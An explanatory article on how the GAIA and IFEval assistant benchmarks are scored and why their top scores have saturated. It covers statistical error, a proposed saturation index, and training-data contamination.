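# Benchmark saturation and the validity of general-assistant tests such as GAIA and IFEval

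## How GAIA and IFEval turn an assistant's answers into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Each task is called an item, and the answers that count as correct make up the answer key. General-assistant benchmarks are meant to measure how well a system helps with many kinds of tasks, rather than with one specialty such as mathematics or law. Two of the best known date from November 2023. GAIA (General AI Assistants) consists of questions that require web searches, files and several steps to answer. IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval) consists of writing requests with explicit conditions, such as a word limit, and measures how often a model meets them.

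Each test scores a system's work as a percentage. The best scores are now very high. The top GAIA entry in June 2026 scored 93.36%, slightly above the 92% that the benchmark's creators reported for humans. How much people can still learn from such a score depends first on how it is produced.

A language model on its own takes in a prompt and writes a reply. To open a web page or run a calculation, it needs a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control program that turns a language model into an agent. A GAIA score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents through the same benchmarks, tested 14 models on GAIA's public questions in two scaffolds and lists each result by model and scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% in one scaffold and 57.6% in the other, although the listed runs also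 differ in the model's reasoning setting. IFEval needs no scaffold, since the model only has to write one reply.

### GAIA's questions

Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets) and AutoGPT (an open-source agent project) created GAIA. Benchmark designers at the time were mostly looking for tasks that people find ever harder, such as professional exams. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) instead wrote questions that are simple for a person to understand but tedious to answer. They compared the idea to "proof of work" in computing, where a solution takes effort to find and almost none to check.

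The benchmark has 466 questions, all in English, some with an attached spreadsheet, image or sound file. The people who wrote and answered the questions noted what each one had required. Web browsing came up in 355 questions, coding or calculation in 154, images, audio or video in 138, and reading various file types in 129. Only 32 needed nothing beyond what a plain language model could already do. (Many questions fall under several of these headings.)

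Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools that a human annotator had used:

- Level 1 (146 questions): no tools, or one tool and no more than five steps.
- Level 2 (245 questions): roughly five to ten steps, with a combination of tools.
- Level 3 (75 questions): any number of steps and tools.

They applied these definitions loosely. A short question with awkward web navigation could land in Level 3.

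The questions also fall into two sets. The validation set has public answers, so developers can test their systems themselves. The test set's answers are private, so developers must upload their system's answers to the official leaderboard to get a score. The paper gives 166 and 300 questions for the two sets, while *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' prompts, counts 165 and 301. The difference does not affect any score. It matters more that anyone who signs up for the dataset can see the test *questions*. The sign-up requirement on Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* page is meant to keep out automated scrapers, and users must agree not to repost the material publicly.

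### One question, from lookup to grade

Mialon and colleagues print the full record of one Level 1 question. It concerns a clinical trial on *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in acne patients between January and May 2018, and the task is to find the trial's actual enrolment as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The annotator who wrote it logged eight steps:

1. Search Google for "nih".
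2. Open the top link.
3. Search that site for "h pylori acne".
4. Click "More" and select the clinical trials.
5. Open the matching result.
6. Check that the dates are right.
7. Switch to the tabular view.
8. Scroll down to the enrolment figure and write it down.

The answer is 90. Finding it took eight minutes and one tool, a web browser. It also took eight steps, more than the five that Level 1 nominally allows.

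An AI system gets the same question, preceded by a standard instruction to report its thoughts and then finish with a final answer, which should be a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Unless the question specifies otherwise, numbers should have no commas or units, and text should contain no articles or abbreviations.

A short program then compares the final answer with the key. The code that Hugging Face publishes has different rules for numbers, text and lists. Here the key is a number, so the program deletes any dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the system's answer, converts the rest into a number and checks whether it equals the key. "90", "90.0" and "$90" pass, but "90 patients" and "ninety" fail because the program cannot convert them. If the key is a word or phrase, the program ignores spaces, punctuation and capitalization, so "sea gull" matches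 "seagull". If the key is a list, the program splits both lists at commas and semicolons, requires the same number of entries, and compares them in order. There is no partial credit, and the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

This kind of matching is quick and leaves no room for a grader's opinion, but it can mark a correct answer wrong. One Level 3 question in the 2023 paper, about the time an astronaut spent in space, ends with an instruction to use commas as thousands separators, yet its key is "White; 5876". A system that follows the instruction and writes "White; 5,876" gets no credit, because the program treats the comma as a separator between entries and counts three where the key has two. The conference version of the paper, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2024), omits the instruction.

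The score does not depend on how a system arrived at 90. Developers may upload the system's reasoning along with its answers, but the leaderboard does not require it. Mialon and colleagues listed not grading the reasoning as a limitation of their test, but several routes can lead to a right answer, and they saw no simple way to grade them.

### Where the 92% comes from

Most of the work went into making sure that every question had exactly one right answer. Paid annotators from the data-labelling company Surge AI wrote questions modelled on the researchers' own and recorded the answer, the steps and the time taken for each. Two other annotators then independently answered each of the 623 new questions, making 1,246 attempts in total.

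Both checkers agreed with the writer on 55% of the questions, only one agreed on 27%, and neither agreed on 18%. The team called a question valid if both checkers agreed with the writer, or if one agreed and the other had clearly made a mistake. By this rule, 68% of the questions were valid without changes. The share fell from 75% at Level 1 to 47% at Level 3, so the hardest questions were also the hardest to write without ambiguity. The team repaired or removed the invalid questions. It estimated that each question took about two hours of annotator time, including checking and repairs.

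The human score comes from this stage, so nobody had to take the finished test to produce it. It is the share of correct answers among the checkers' attempts on *valid* questions: 94% at Level 1, 92% at Level 2, 87% at Level 3, and 92% overall. Counting only valid questions raises the score considerably. A question is excluded if both checkers disagreed with the writer, so every remaining question has at least one correct checker and the score could not have been below 50%. Over all 623 questions, the published shares imply that a little over two thirds of the checkers' answers matched the writer's. Many of the misses were surely due to flawed questions, which is why they are left out. Still, the 92% is best read as the rate at which careful people avoid slips on clean questions, not as an upper limit on what a person or a machine could score.

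The annotators who did the checking all lived in the United States, and most had a university degree, including 26% with a master's and 17% with a doctorate. Mialon and colleagues describe them as non-experts, which is fair for the questions' subjects, but they also refer to the robustness of "the average human", and this group was better educated than average.

### The results of 2023

Against the human 92%, the best AI result in the paper was 15%. It came from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with plugins, which were add-ons for browsing, reading files and calculating. The paper's figures by level, in per cent:

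| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no tools | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4, no tools | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Search engine | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |

For the search-engine row, the researchers typed each question into a search engine and looked for the answer on the first page of results. This method almost always failed, which is decent evidence that the answers were not available in plain text on the web in 2023.

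The 15% is a rough estimate, now of historical interest only. GPT-4 could not pick its own plugins at the time, so the researchers picked them by hand for each question, based on their best guess of what it needed. They called the result an "oracle" estimate and warned that others could not reproduce it exactly, since plugins kept changing or vanishing from OpenAI's store. The table also gives an early sign of how much the scaffold matters, as GPT-4 got 9% of the Level 1 questions right with no tools, 14% inside AutoGPT and 30% with hand-picked plugins.

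### What GAIA's creators promised, and what they predicted

Mialon and colleagues had four aims. The questions should be challenging and rooted in the real world, so that a system has to deal with the open web rather than an artificial environment. The results should be easy to interpret, so they chose a few hundred curated questions over many thousands of mixed quality, and kept them simple enough for a reader to follow a system's reasoning. The test should be hard to game. It should also be simple to use, with short factual answers, automatic grading and no worked examples in the prompt, so that the evaluation setup has little influence on the score. The three GPT-4 results above seem to conflict with that last goal, though the researchers were thinking mainly of the wording and number of prompts.

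The GAIA paper argues that its benchmark is hard to game for several reasons. Question writers were instructed to make sure that no answer existed on the internet in plain text, so a model should not have read it in training. A system must also complete a chain of steps that differs from question to question, which rules out guessing, whereas faulty reasoning can still lead to the right option on a multiple-choice test. If a system did produce a memorised answer, a person reading its reasoning could notice. The paper therefore concludes that "a progress in accuracy reflects actual system progress".

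The argument depends on the answers not being online. That assumption is based on the web as it was when each question was written, and it fails once someone posts the answers. Checking the assistant's reasoning is a safeguard, but scoring does not require anyone to read it.

The researchers did not expect the protection to last. They wrote that GAIA was "likely to decay over time", either because its contents would get into training data or because information needed for some answers would disappear from the web. They called static benchmarks "broken benchmarks in the making" and suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones every year.

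In July 2026 an individual developer audited GAIA's 165 public validation questions and posted a corrected set, *GAIA-Verified*, on Hugging Face. The developer judged 27 of the questions (16.4%) defective, removed 18 and corrected the answer key for the other nine. Most of the defects came from sources that had changed or disappeared since 2023 and from questions that, read literally, lead to a different answer from the one in the key. Annotator error was less common. Two keys contain an article ("a" or "the"), which GAIA's instructions forbid and the scoring program does not strip out, so a system that follows the instructions is marked wrong on those questions. These verdicts are one person's judgement, but the evidence for each is public. Outsiders cannot audit the test set in the same way because its answers are private. The maintainers of Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* have stopped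 accepting scores on the validation set, which they describe as "no longer informative".

### IFEval: conditions that a program can check

IFEval doesn't check responses against an answer key as GAIA does. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google and Yale started from the difficulty of judging whether a model has followed instructions. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree. A second model can do the grading, but its mistakes affect the score. Some instructions, such as a request for "a funny tone", have no clear standard.

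IFEval tests only verifiable constraints, meaning instructions about the output that a short program can check. It has 25 types of constraint. Some set a minimum, maximum or approximate number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others concern keywords to include or avoid, the language of the reply, capital letters, commas, a title in double angle brackets, a fixed closing phrase, or output in JSON, a data format. To build the prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and then vary the phrasing, and checked and edited every prompt by hand. This produced 541 prompts. *M-IFEval* (2025), a paper that extends the test to Spanish, French and Japanese, counts 305 prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three, for a total of 834 constraints.

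The *IFEval* documentation in Inspect Evals, an open collection of test code, includes a typical prompt with three constraints. The model must summarise the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in 300 words or more, use no commas, and highlight at least three sections with titles. Suppose the reply has 340 words and four highlighted sections, but also a comma after "Raymond III", where one would normally go in English. The program counts the words (pass), counts the highlighted sections (pass) and looks for commas (fail). It does not check whether the summary is accurate or good.

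Scoring by instruction gives credit for each constraint separately, so this reply gets two out of three. Scoring by prompt gives credit only if a reply meets every constraint, so this one gets none.

Zhou and colleagues also distinguish strict from loose scoring. Under strict scoring, the program checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it, which can be unfair. For example, if the prompt requires an email to end with a certain postscript and the model puts that postscript in bold, the formatting marks break the match. Under loose scoring, the program checks the original reply and the seven versions made by removing the bold and italic marks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these. The reply passes if any of the eight versions does. However, loose scoring can pass a reply that breaks the instruction, since a reply over its word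 limit may meet the limit once its first line is removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore offered the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

IFEval produces four scores, because results can be counted by prompt or by instruction, under strict or loose scoring. In the original paper, GPT-4 got 76.9% by prompt and 83.6% by instruction under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. Some evaluators average all four, as Inspect Evals does and as the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) did for a family of open models. For GPT-4 the average is 81.3%. An "IFEval score" reported without further detail could therefore be any of five numbers, which for GPT-4 differ by up to 8.5 points on the same replies.

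The score by prompt is lower because a reply must meet every constraint in the prompt to count. Suppose a model meets each constraint 95% of the time and its failures are independent, so missing one constraint doesn't change its chance of missing another. It then meets all three constraints in a prompt with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Without independence, the figure could lie anywhere between 85%, if no two failures ever fall in the same reply, and 95%, if all three constraints always fail together. On IFEval's actual mix of prompts with one, two and three constraints, a model with independent failures would score about 92% by prompt and 95% by instruction.

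The assumption fits the 2023 results quite well. GPT-4's strict score of 83.6% by instruction would imply 76.4% by prompt, and the measured figure was 76.9%. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the same calculation gives 43.6%, and the paper reports 43.1%. However, most IFEval prompts have only one constraint, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how a model handles many constraints at once.

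### How much of a score is chance

A score also depends on which items happen to be in the benchmark. With a different 300 questions of the same kind, the same system would have done a little better or worse. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool of questions. If each item is simply right or wrong, a score *p* (as a fraction) on *n* items then has a standard error of

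√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

For a score of 90% on 300 items, about the size of GAIA's test set, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 86.6% to 93.4%. The same score has a standard error of 2.3 points on GAIA's 165 public questions and 1.3 points on IFEval's 541 prompts. IFEval's instruction-level scores need an adjustment because constraints in the same prompt are checked against the same reply, so their results are not independent. Inspect Evals groups them by prompt when it calculates the standard error.

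When two systems are compared, both scores contain chance error. If both score around 90% on 300 questions and only the percentages are known, the standard error of the gap between them is about 2.4 points, so a gap of less than about 4.8 points could be due to chance. Miller recommends comparing the systems question by question instead. Systems tend to find the same questions hard, and this comparison cancels out that shared error. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the gap falls to 1.7 points. This method requires the results for each question, which a leaderboard of percentages does not provide.

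The formula is an approximation that works best with many items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that methods of this type suit benchmarks with thousands of items but give inadequate estimates of uncertainty for those with fewer than a few hundred. GAIA's public set has 165. If a system answers all of them correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the system could still get similar questions wrong.

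The standard error also does not account for defects in the answer key or the choice of which run to report. Mialon and colleagues averaged three runs wherever they could automate the test, but the GAIA leaderboard shows only the best run, which tends to raise scores by an amount the standard error does not include.

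## Saturation: when a test no longer separates the best systems

In 2023, the best AI system scored 77 points below the human annotators on GAIA, so a chance error of two or three points hardly mattered. The gaps between the leading systems are now smaller than that error, so their order on a leaderboard could easily be due to chance.

### Saturated, stagnated, or past the human score

Some people call a benchmark saturated when AI systems have caught up with humans, others when there is nothing left to gain, and others when the top scores are close together. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) proposed calling a benchmark *saturated* if its scores no longer reliably separate the top systems and are near the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores don't separate the top systems but are well below that maximum, the benchmark has *stagnated*.

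In two of their examples, the five best models were tied, but they were near the maximum score on only one of the tests. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so they had almost nothing left to gain. On LiveBench, a general test that its makers update regularly, the top five were just as close together, but at about 79%, so about a fifth of the points remained.

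Stagnation can end without any change to the test. In conference slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a benchmark that became informative again after a breakthrough in how models work. That can't happen on a saturated test, because even a much better system can't score much higher.

Neither condition involves human scores. If humans score 80% on a large test and three AI systems score 84%, 90% and 96%, all three have passed the human score, but the test still separates them. Akhtar and colleagues left human scores out of their definition for this reason, and because many benchmarks have no human score or an unreliable one.

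Whether a test is saturated also depends on which systems are being compared. On Princeton HAL's *Robustness on GAIA* page, which reports how agents cope with reworded prompts and faulty tools, the listed agents' accuracy on GAIA ranges from 20.0% to 74.7%. GAIA is therefore very useful for choosing among those agents, but less so for comparing the systems at the top of the official leaderboard.

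### GAIA's rise from 15% to 93%

GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins scored 15% on GAIA in the 2023 paper, and a leading result in late 2024 was 40.5%. By 16 April 2026, two systems were tied for first place at 92.36%, according to a public list of agent results kept by Steel.dev. Hugging Face dates the next record, 93.36%, to 3 June 2026, about two and a half years after the paper. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 48 extremely hard mathematics problems, rose faster, from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 38% in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026.

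The June entry answered 281 of GAIA's 301 withheld questions correctly. The next four percentages on Steel.dev's April list correspond to 278, 278, 276 and 275 correct answers. If no other system entered the top five between April and June, six questions separated first place from fifth.

That gap is 2.0 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. The June leader was 4.3 points ahead of the entries in 12th to 15th place, slightly less than the roughly 4.5 points needed to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. The percentages alone therefore don't show that the leader is better than any of the next fourteen entries.

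These entries are also less varied than their names suggest. Several are successive versions of one system, and most combine models from the same few families, mainly GPT, Gemini and Claude. Systems built on the same model families will probably fail on many of the same questions.

GAIA's top systems are therefore tied, which meets one condition for saturation. The other condition is harder to check because nobody outside the GAIA team knows how many of the withheld questions have a faulty key. The independent audit of the public questions found some defect in 16.4% of them. At that rate, about 49 of the withheld questions would be defective, yet the June leader missed only 20. The withheld questions may have fewer defects, or systems may match some defective keys, for instance by finding an old version of a web page that has since changed. Either way, the leader can gain at most 6.6 points,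 and some of those probably depend on flawed questions. GAIA is saturated, or close enough that the difference has little practical importance.

### What it means to pass the human score

The June entry's 93.36% is above the human 92%, but the lead is not spread evenly over the three levels. These are the published percentages:

| | Questions | Human annotators | June 2026 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
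| Level 1 | 93 | 93.9 | 97.85 |
| Level 2 | 159 | 91.8 | 91.82 |
| Level 3 | 49 | 87.3 | 87.76 |
| All | 301 | 92 | 93.36 |

(The question counts are those of the withheld set, while the human scores cover the whole benchmark.)

The published figures for the entry differ by one Level 3 question, which changes the score at that level by about two percentage points. *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), by the company that built the system, reports 91, 146 and 44 correct answers at the three levels, for a total of 281 and a Level 3 score of 89.80%. The leaderboard's Level 3 score of 87.76% corresponds to 43 correct answers, which would make the total 280 and the overall score 93.02%.

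The system clearly outperforms people only on the easiest questions. At Level 2 the scores are equal. At Level 3 the system leads by half a point or by two and a half, depending on whose count is right, but the standard error there is almost five points. Its overall lead of 1.4 points is about as large as the standard error of its score, so it is safer to say that the system has matched the human score than that it has beaten it.

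The two scores also come from different procedures, since the annotators were checking draft questions and the leaderboard shows only a system's best run. CustomGPT.ai spent about $30,000 over five months on its scaffold, which checks every step and has up to seven fallback methods for a task as simple as fetching a web page. People lose points on GAIA mostly through small mistakes, and a program that checks every step ought to make fewer of them.

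The result is still impressive, because in 2023 no system could answer a single Level 3 question. Now, with enough engineering, a system can match careful and fairly well-educated people on clearly worded research questions with one short answer. This doesn't show that it can match them on work where the request is vague, the answer is long or nobody has checked that a right answer exists. CustomGPT.ai similarly writes in its own post that the score does not make the system better than humans in general.

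A top score of 92% does not in itself make GAIA saturated. If the leading systems had scored 93%, 88% and 80%, the benchmark would still have been useful for ranking them.

### How far IFEval has saturated

GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of IFEval's prompts in 2023. In late 2026, LLM Reference, a website that collects published scores, listed IFEval results for 151 models, and the top five scored between 94.8% and 96.8%. If these were all scores by prompt, the leader would have failed about 17 of the 541 prompts. The 2.0-point gap between first and fifth place is too small to rule out chance, which would take a gap of about 2.4 points.

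Model size no longer seems to affect scores much. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, in second place, has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion, scored lower, at 92.4%. It would be odd to conclude from these scores that the smaller model is the better assistant.

The order of the list is not very reliable, because developers reported most of the scores themselves, using settings that differ or are not given. The third-place score is a strict prompt-level score averaged over four replies to each prompt, while the first-place score has no recorded details. GPT-4's IFEval result varied by up to 8.5 points depending on the scoring method, which is four times the gap between first and fifth place on this list.

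IFEval therefore meets both conditions for saturation among the top models. It still separates weaker models, since the lowest score on the list was 6.2%. A developer can use it to check whether a new model follows simple instructions at all, but not to find out which strong model follows them best.

### Putting a number on saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turned the idea of a tie into a saturation index, *S*, which anyone can calculate from a leaderboard and the number of items in the test. The calculation has four steps:

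1. Take the highest score, *s*₁, and the fifth highest, *s*₅, as fractions.
2. Replace the number of items *n* with a smaller "effective" number, *n*eff = *n*^α. The default exponent α is 0.5, which makes it the square root of *n*.
3. Divide the gap between the two scores by its standard error, calculated with the effective number: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*eff ).
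4. Calculate *S* = exp(−*R*²).

If the two scores are equal, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap grows relative to its standard error, *S* falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when *S* is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 up to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 up to 0.7, low from 0.01 up to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

The choice of exponent can change a test's saturation from high to low, even when the questions and scores stay the same. For example, a test might have 300 questions, a top score of 93.36% and a hypothetical fifth-place score of 90%. With an exponent of 0.5, the effective number of questions is √300, or about 17. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is then 9.4 points, *R* is 0.36 and *S* is 0.88, so saturation is high. With an exponent of 1, all 300 questions count. The standard error falls to 2.25 points, *R* rises to 1.49 and *S* falls to 0.11,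 so saturation is low.

The effect is so large because *R*² is proportional to the effective number of items. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 1 multiplies *R*² by √*n*, which raises *S* to the power √*n*. For 300 questions, this raises 0.88 to about the 17th power.

Akhtar and colleagues used the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With an exponent of 1, the largest would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. In the conference version of the paper, they also tested how much the choice matters. Benchmarks kept nearly the same order from most to least saturated under both exponents, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be identical), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. The researchers reply that most changes were between neighbouring labels, and that the labels are meant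 as rough ranges on a continuous scale rather than strict thresholds. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it is less help to someone who wants to know whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

The next table applies both exponents to five benchmarks from the paper and to the GAIA and IFEval scores given above. The fourth column shows the gap between first and fifth place in ordinary standard errors, calculated using every item. A value above 1.96 would normally be considered statistically significant at the 5% level.

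| Benchmark | Items | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors | *S*, exponent 0.5 | *S*, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| GAIA | 301 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| IFEval | 541 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
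| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

With the default exponent, LiveCodeBench (a programming test) counts as highly saturated even though its first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart, which is normally good evidence of a real difference. An exponent of 1 causes the opposite error, labeling IFEval's saturation "low" even though its top five models can't be told apart. For GAIA and IFEval, the ordinary comparison using standard errors is enough, since it shows a tie on both and doesn't require choosing an exponent.

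The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it contains no estimate of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead, so the best system always counts as being at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, though its leaders score only 79%. The same gap between two scores also produces a higher index in the middle of the scale, where the standard error is larger. If the scores in the worked example were 51.7% and 48.3%, *S* would be 0.96 instead of 0.88.

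The researchers acknowledge that a high index can reflect a limit of current models rather than a finished task, so *S* would be more accurately called an index of ties. They add that it is often hard to tell saturation from stagnation because good estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rare.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that were text-only, clearly documented, in regular use and covered by a good leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps. The final 60 include IFEval but not GAIA. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

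Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more. The researchers then tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate faster:

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No difference found |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English, 16 multilingual | English tests were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
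| Human-written tests last longer than synthetic ones | 24 expert, 18 crowdsourced, 13 mixed, 5 synthetic | Expert-written tests lasted longer than crowdsourced ones; synthetic tests were too new to judge |
| Multiple choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open answers | 28 closed, 31 open | No difference found |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60 | A weak trend with age, and no clear link with popularity once age was accounted for |
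| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 with templates, 46 without | No significant difference |

The result for private tests attracted the most attention, since many benchmark designers hide their answers to make a test last. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel write that private test sets have "no protective effect". The study failed to find a benefit, but its evidence is too thin to show that there isn't one. The current version of the paper counts only four private benchmarks. If 29 of 60 benchmarks are highly saturated, four picked at random will include none of the 29 about 6% of the time. So even if none of the four private tests had been highly saturated, a simple count would have fallen just short of the usual 5% standard for evidence. The conference version counts eight, which makes the comparison better but still weak.

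Secrecy may still be useful despite this result, because people hide answers mainly to stop systems from copying them. Models might tie on a public test because they have all memorised it, and on a private test because they can all do the task. The two tests would have the same saturation index, but only the private test's scores would mean much. The researchers' advice is more careful than their slide. They say that designers should not rely on private test sets *alone*, because developers learn what kind of question to expect even when they never see the answers. GAIA fits this description, as its top scores bunched together while the test answers were still private.

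The finding on age has a similar weakness. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Age did stand out in a larger analysis that considered all the properties at once, and the researchers conclude that years of repeated use gradually push the top scores together. That could well be right, but older tests were also written for weaker models, so they may be easier. The researchers accept that their data cannot identify the cause.

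Test size was the other property that stood out in the larger analysis, with bigger tests less saturated. This is partly arithmetic, because the formula includes the number of items, so a larger test always has a lower index for the same two scores. In the worked example, 10,000 questions instead of 300 would reduce *S* from 0.88 to 0.48. Larger tests are still useful because they can detect smaller differences, but this result isn't an independent discovery about how benchmarks age.

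*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), a paper on checking multiple-choice tests for flaws, raises the more general objection that an index based on leaderboards can't diagnose what in the questions caused the saturation. Akhtar and colleagues also note that many leaderboards are out of date, that developers choose which results to report, and that different leaderboards may test the same benchmark in different ways. IFEval's list has all three problems.

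### When a tie is good news

Akhtar and colleagues don't regard saturation as bad in itself. If a test is valid and measures a clearly defined skill, scores near the ceiling mean that the best systems have mastered that skill. A driving test, for example, is still useful if every competent driver passes. Saturation is a problem when scores bunch together because the test is too small or too narrow to detect differences that matter. In the slides, Akhtar and Reuel describe saturation on a benchmark with known flaws as the worst case, because people may wrongly think that a question about AI's abilities has been settled.

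Many models can now follow IFEval instructions such as keeping to a word limit or avoiding commas, and several systems can reliably finish the short research tasks in GAIA. These are real achievements if the scores are genuine, but systems tied at 92% may still differ in how well they handle harder tasks.

Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, attributes much of the saturation on agent benchmarks to scoring that records only a pass or a fail. Under such scoring, a system that goes directly to the right answer gets the same result as one that makes many mistakes first.

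*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences reveal which system is better. The researchers, from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, recreated saturation with older models and tests in mathematics, science, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they selected the questions that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved. They then tried to predict how well each newer model would do on the harder questions from its correct solutions to the selected ones, including its reasoning and any tool use. Every solution was correct, so correctness alone could not help with the predictions.

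The best method had a language model compare two solutions at a time. Over 16 newer models, its average squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one. This baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones, and some of the improvement may come from recognising newer models as a group rather than from ranking them against each other. Three other methods, including one that scored each solution separately, did not reliably beat the baseline.

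In mathematics and science, even the best method did no better than the baseline in four of the ten half-years tested. It also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems differently from the older models used for calibration.

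## Contamination in training: questions and answers the model has already seen

Training contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, or close variants of them. The model may then repeat answers it could not have worked out, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

### What the model may have seen

Contamination is worst when the training data contains a question together with its answer. A model that had read GAIA's example question about acne patients followed by "90" could answer it without a browser. For IFEval, the equivalent is training data that contains a prompt and a reply that meets its conditions.

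Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. By that rule GAIA's test set leaked long ago, because its questions aren't secret and every test run sends them to a model. Withholding the answers gives some protection, since a question alone doesn't tell a model the answer, but that protection weakens as systems improve. The best system now gets about 93% of the test questions right, so anyone with such a system could produce a nearly complete answer key and train a model on it.

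A model may have seen a paraphrase of a test question in training, with the same problem but different wording, names or language. In the mildest form of exposure, it has seen only a fact that supplies an intermediate step. Mialon and colleagues saw this in 2023, when GPT-4 without tools solved some GAIA questions for which the annotators had browsed the web. They explained that this was mostly because GPT-4 had memorised pieces of information and could combine them.

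GAIA's creators accepted that a system might remember a piece of evidence instead of looking it up. They did not count this as cheating, and they did not try to grade tool use separately. That is reasonable for a test of assistants, since a user who wants an answer doesn't mind where it came from. But many people read a GAIA score as a measure of how well a system can do research on the web, and remembered facts inflate that measure. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) similarly counts earlier access to information as contamination only if it lets a system reach the score without using the ability being tested.

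### Searching the training data

The most direct check for contamination is to compare the training data with the benchmark. Developers usually look for shared runs of text, such as 50 identical characters in a row. This finds exact copies but misses reworded ones, and only people with access to the training data can do it.

A benchmark's creators can make its files easier to find in training data by putting a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in each one. Developers can then delete any document that contains the string, and outsiders can test whether a model can complete it. Neither method works if someone copies a question and its answer into a blog post without the marker.

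In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the usual filters miss. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training items that teach a model to solve a test item even though the wording differs. The search covered all of the later training data and a 1% sample of the earlier, much larger part. An automated search picked out the most similar items, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

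They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Even exact copies had slipped through: Olmo's training data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. (The Olmo team has since fixed this.)

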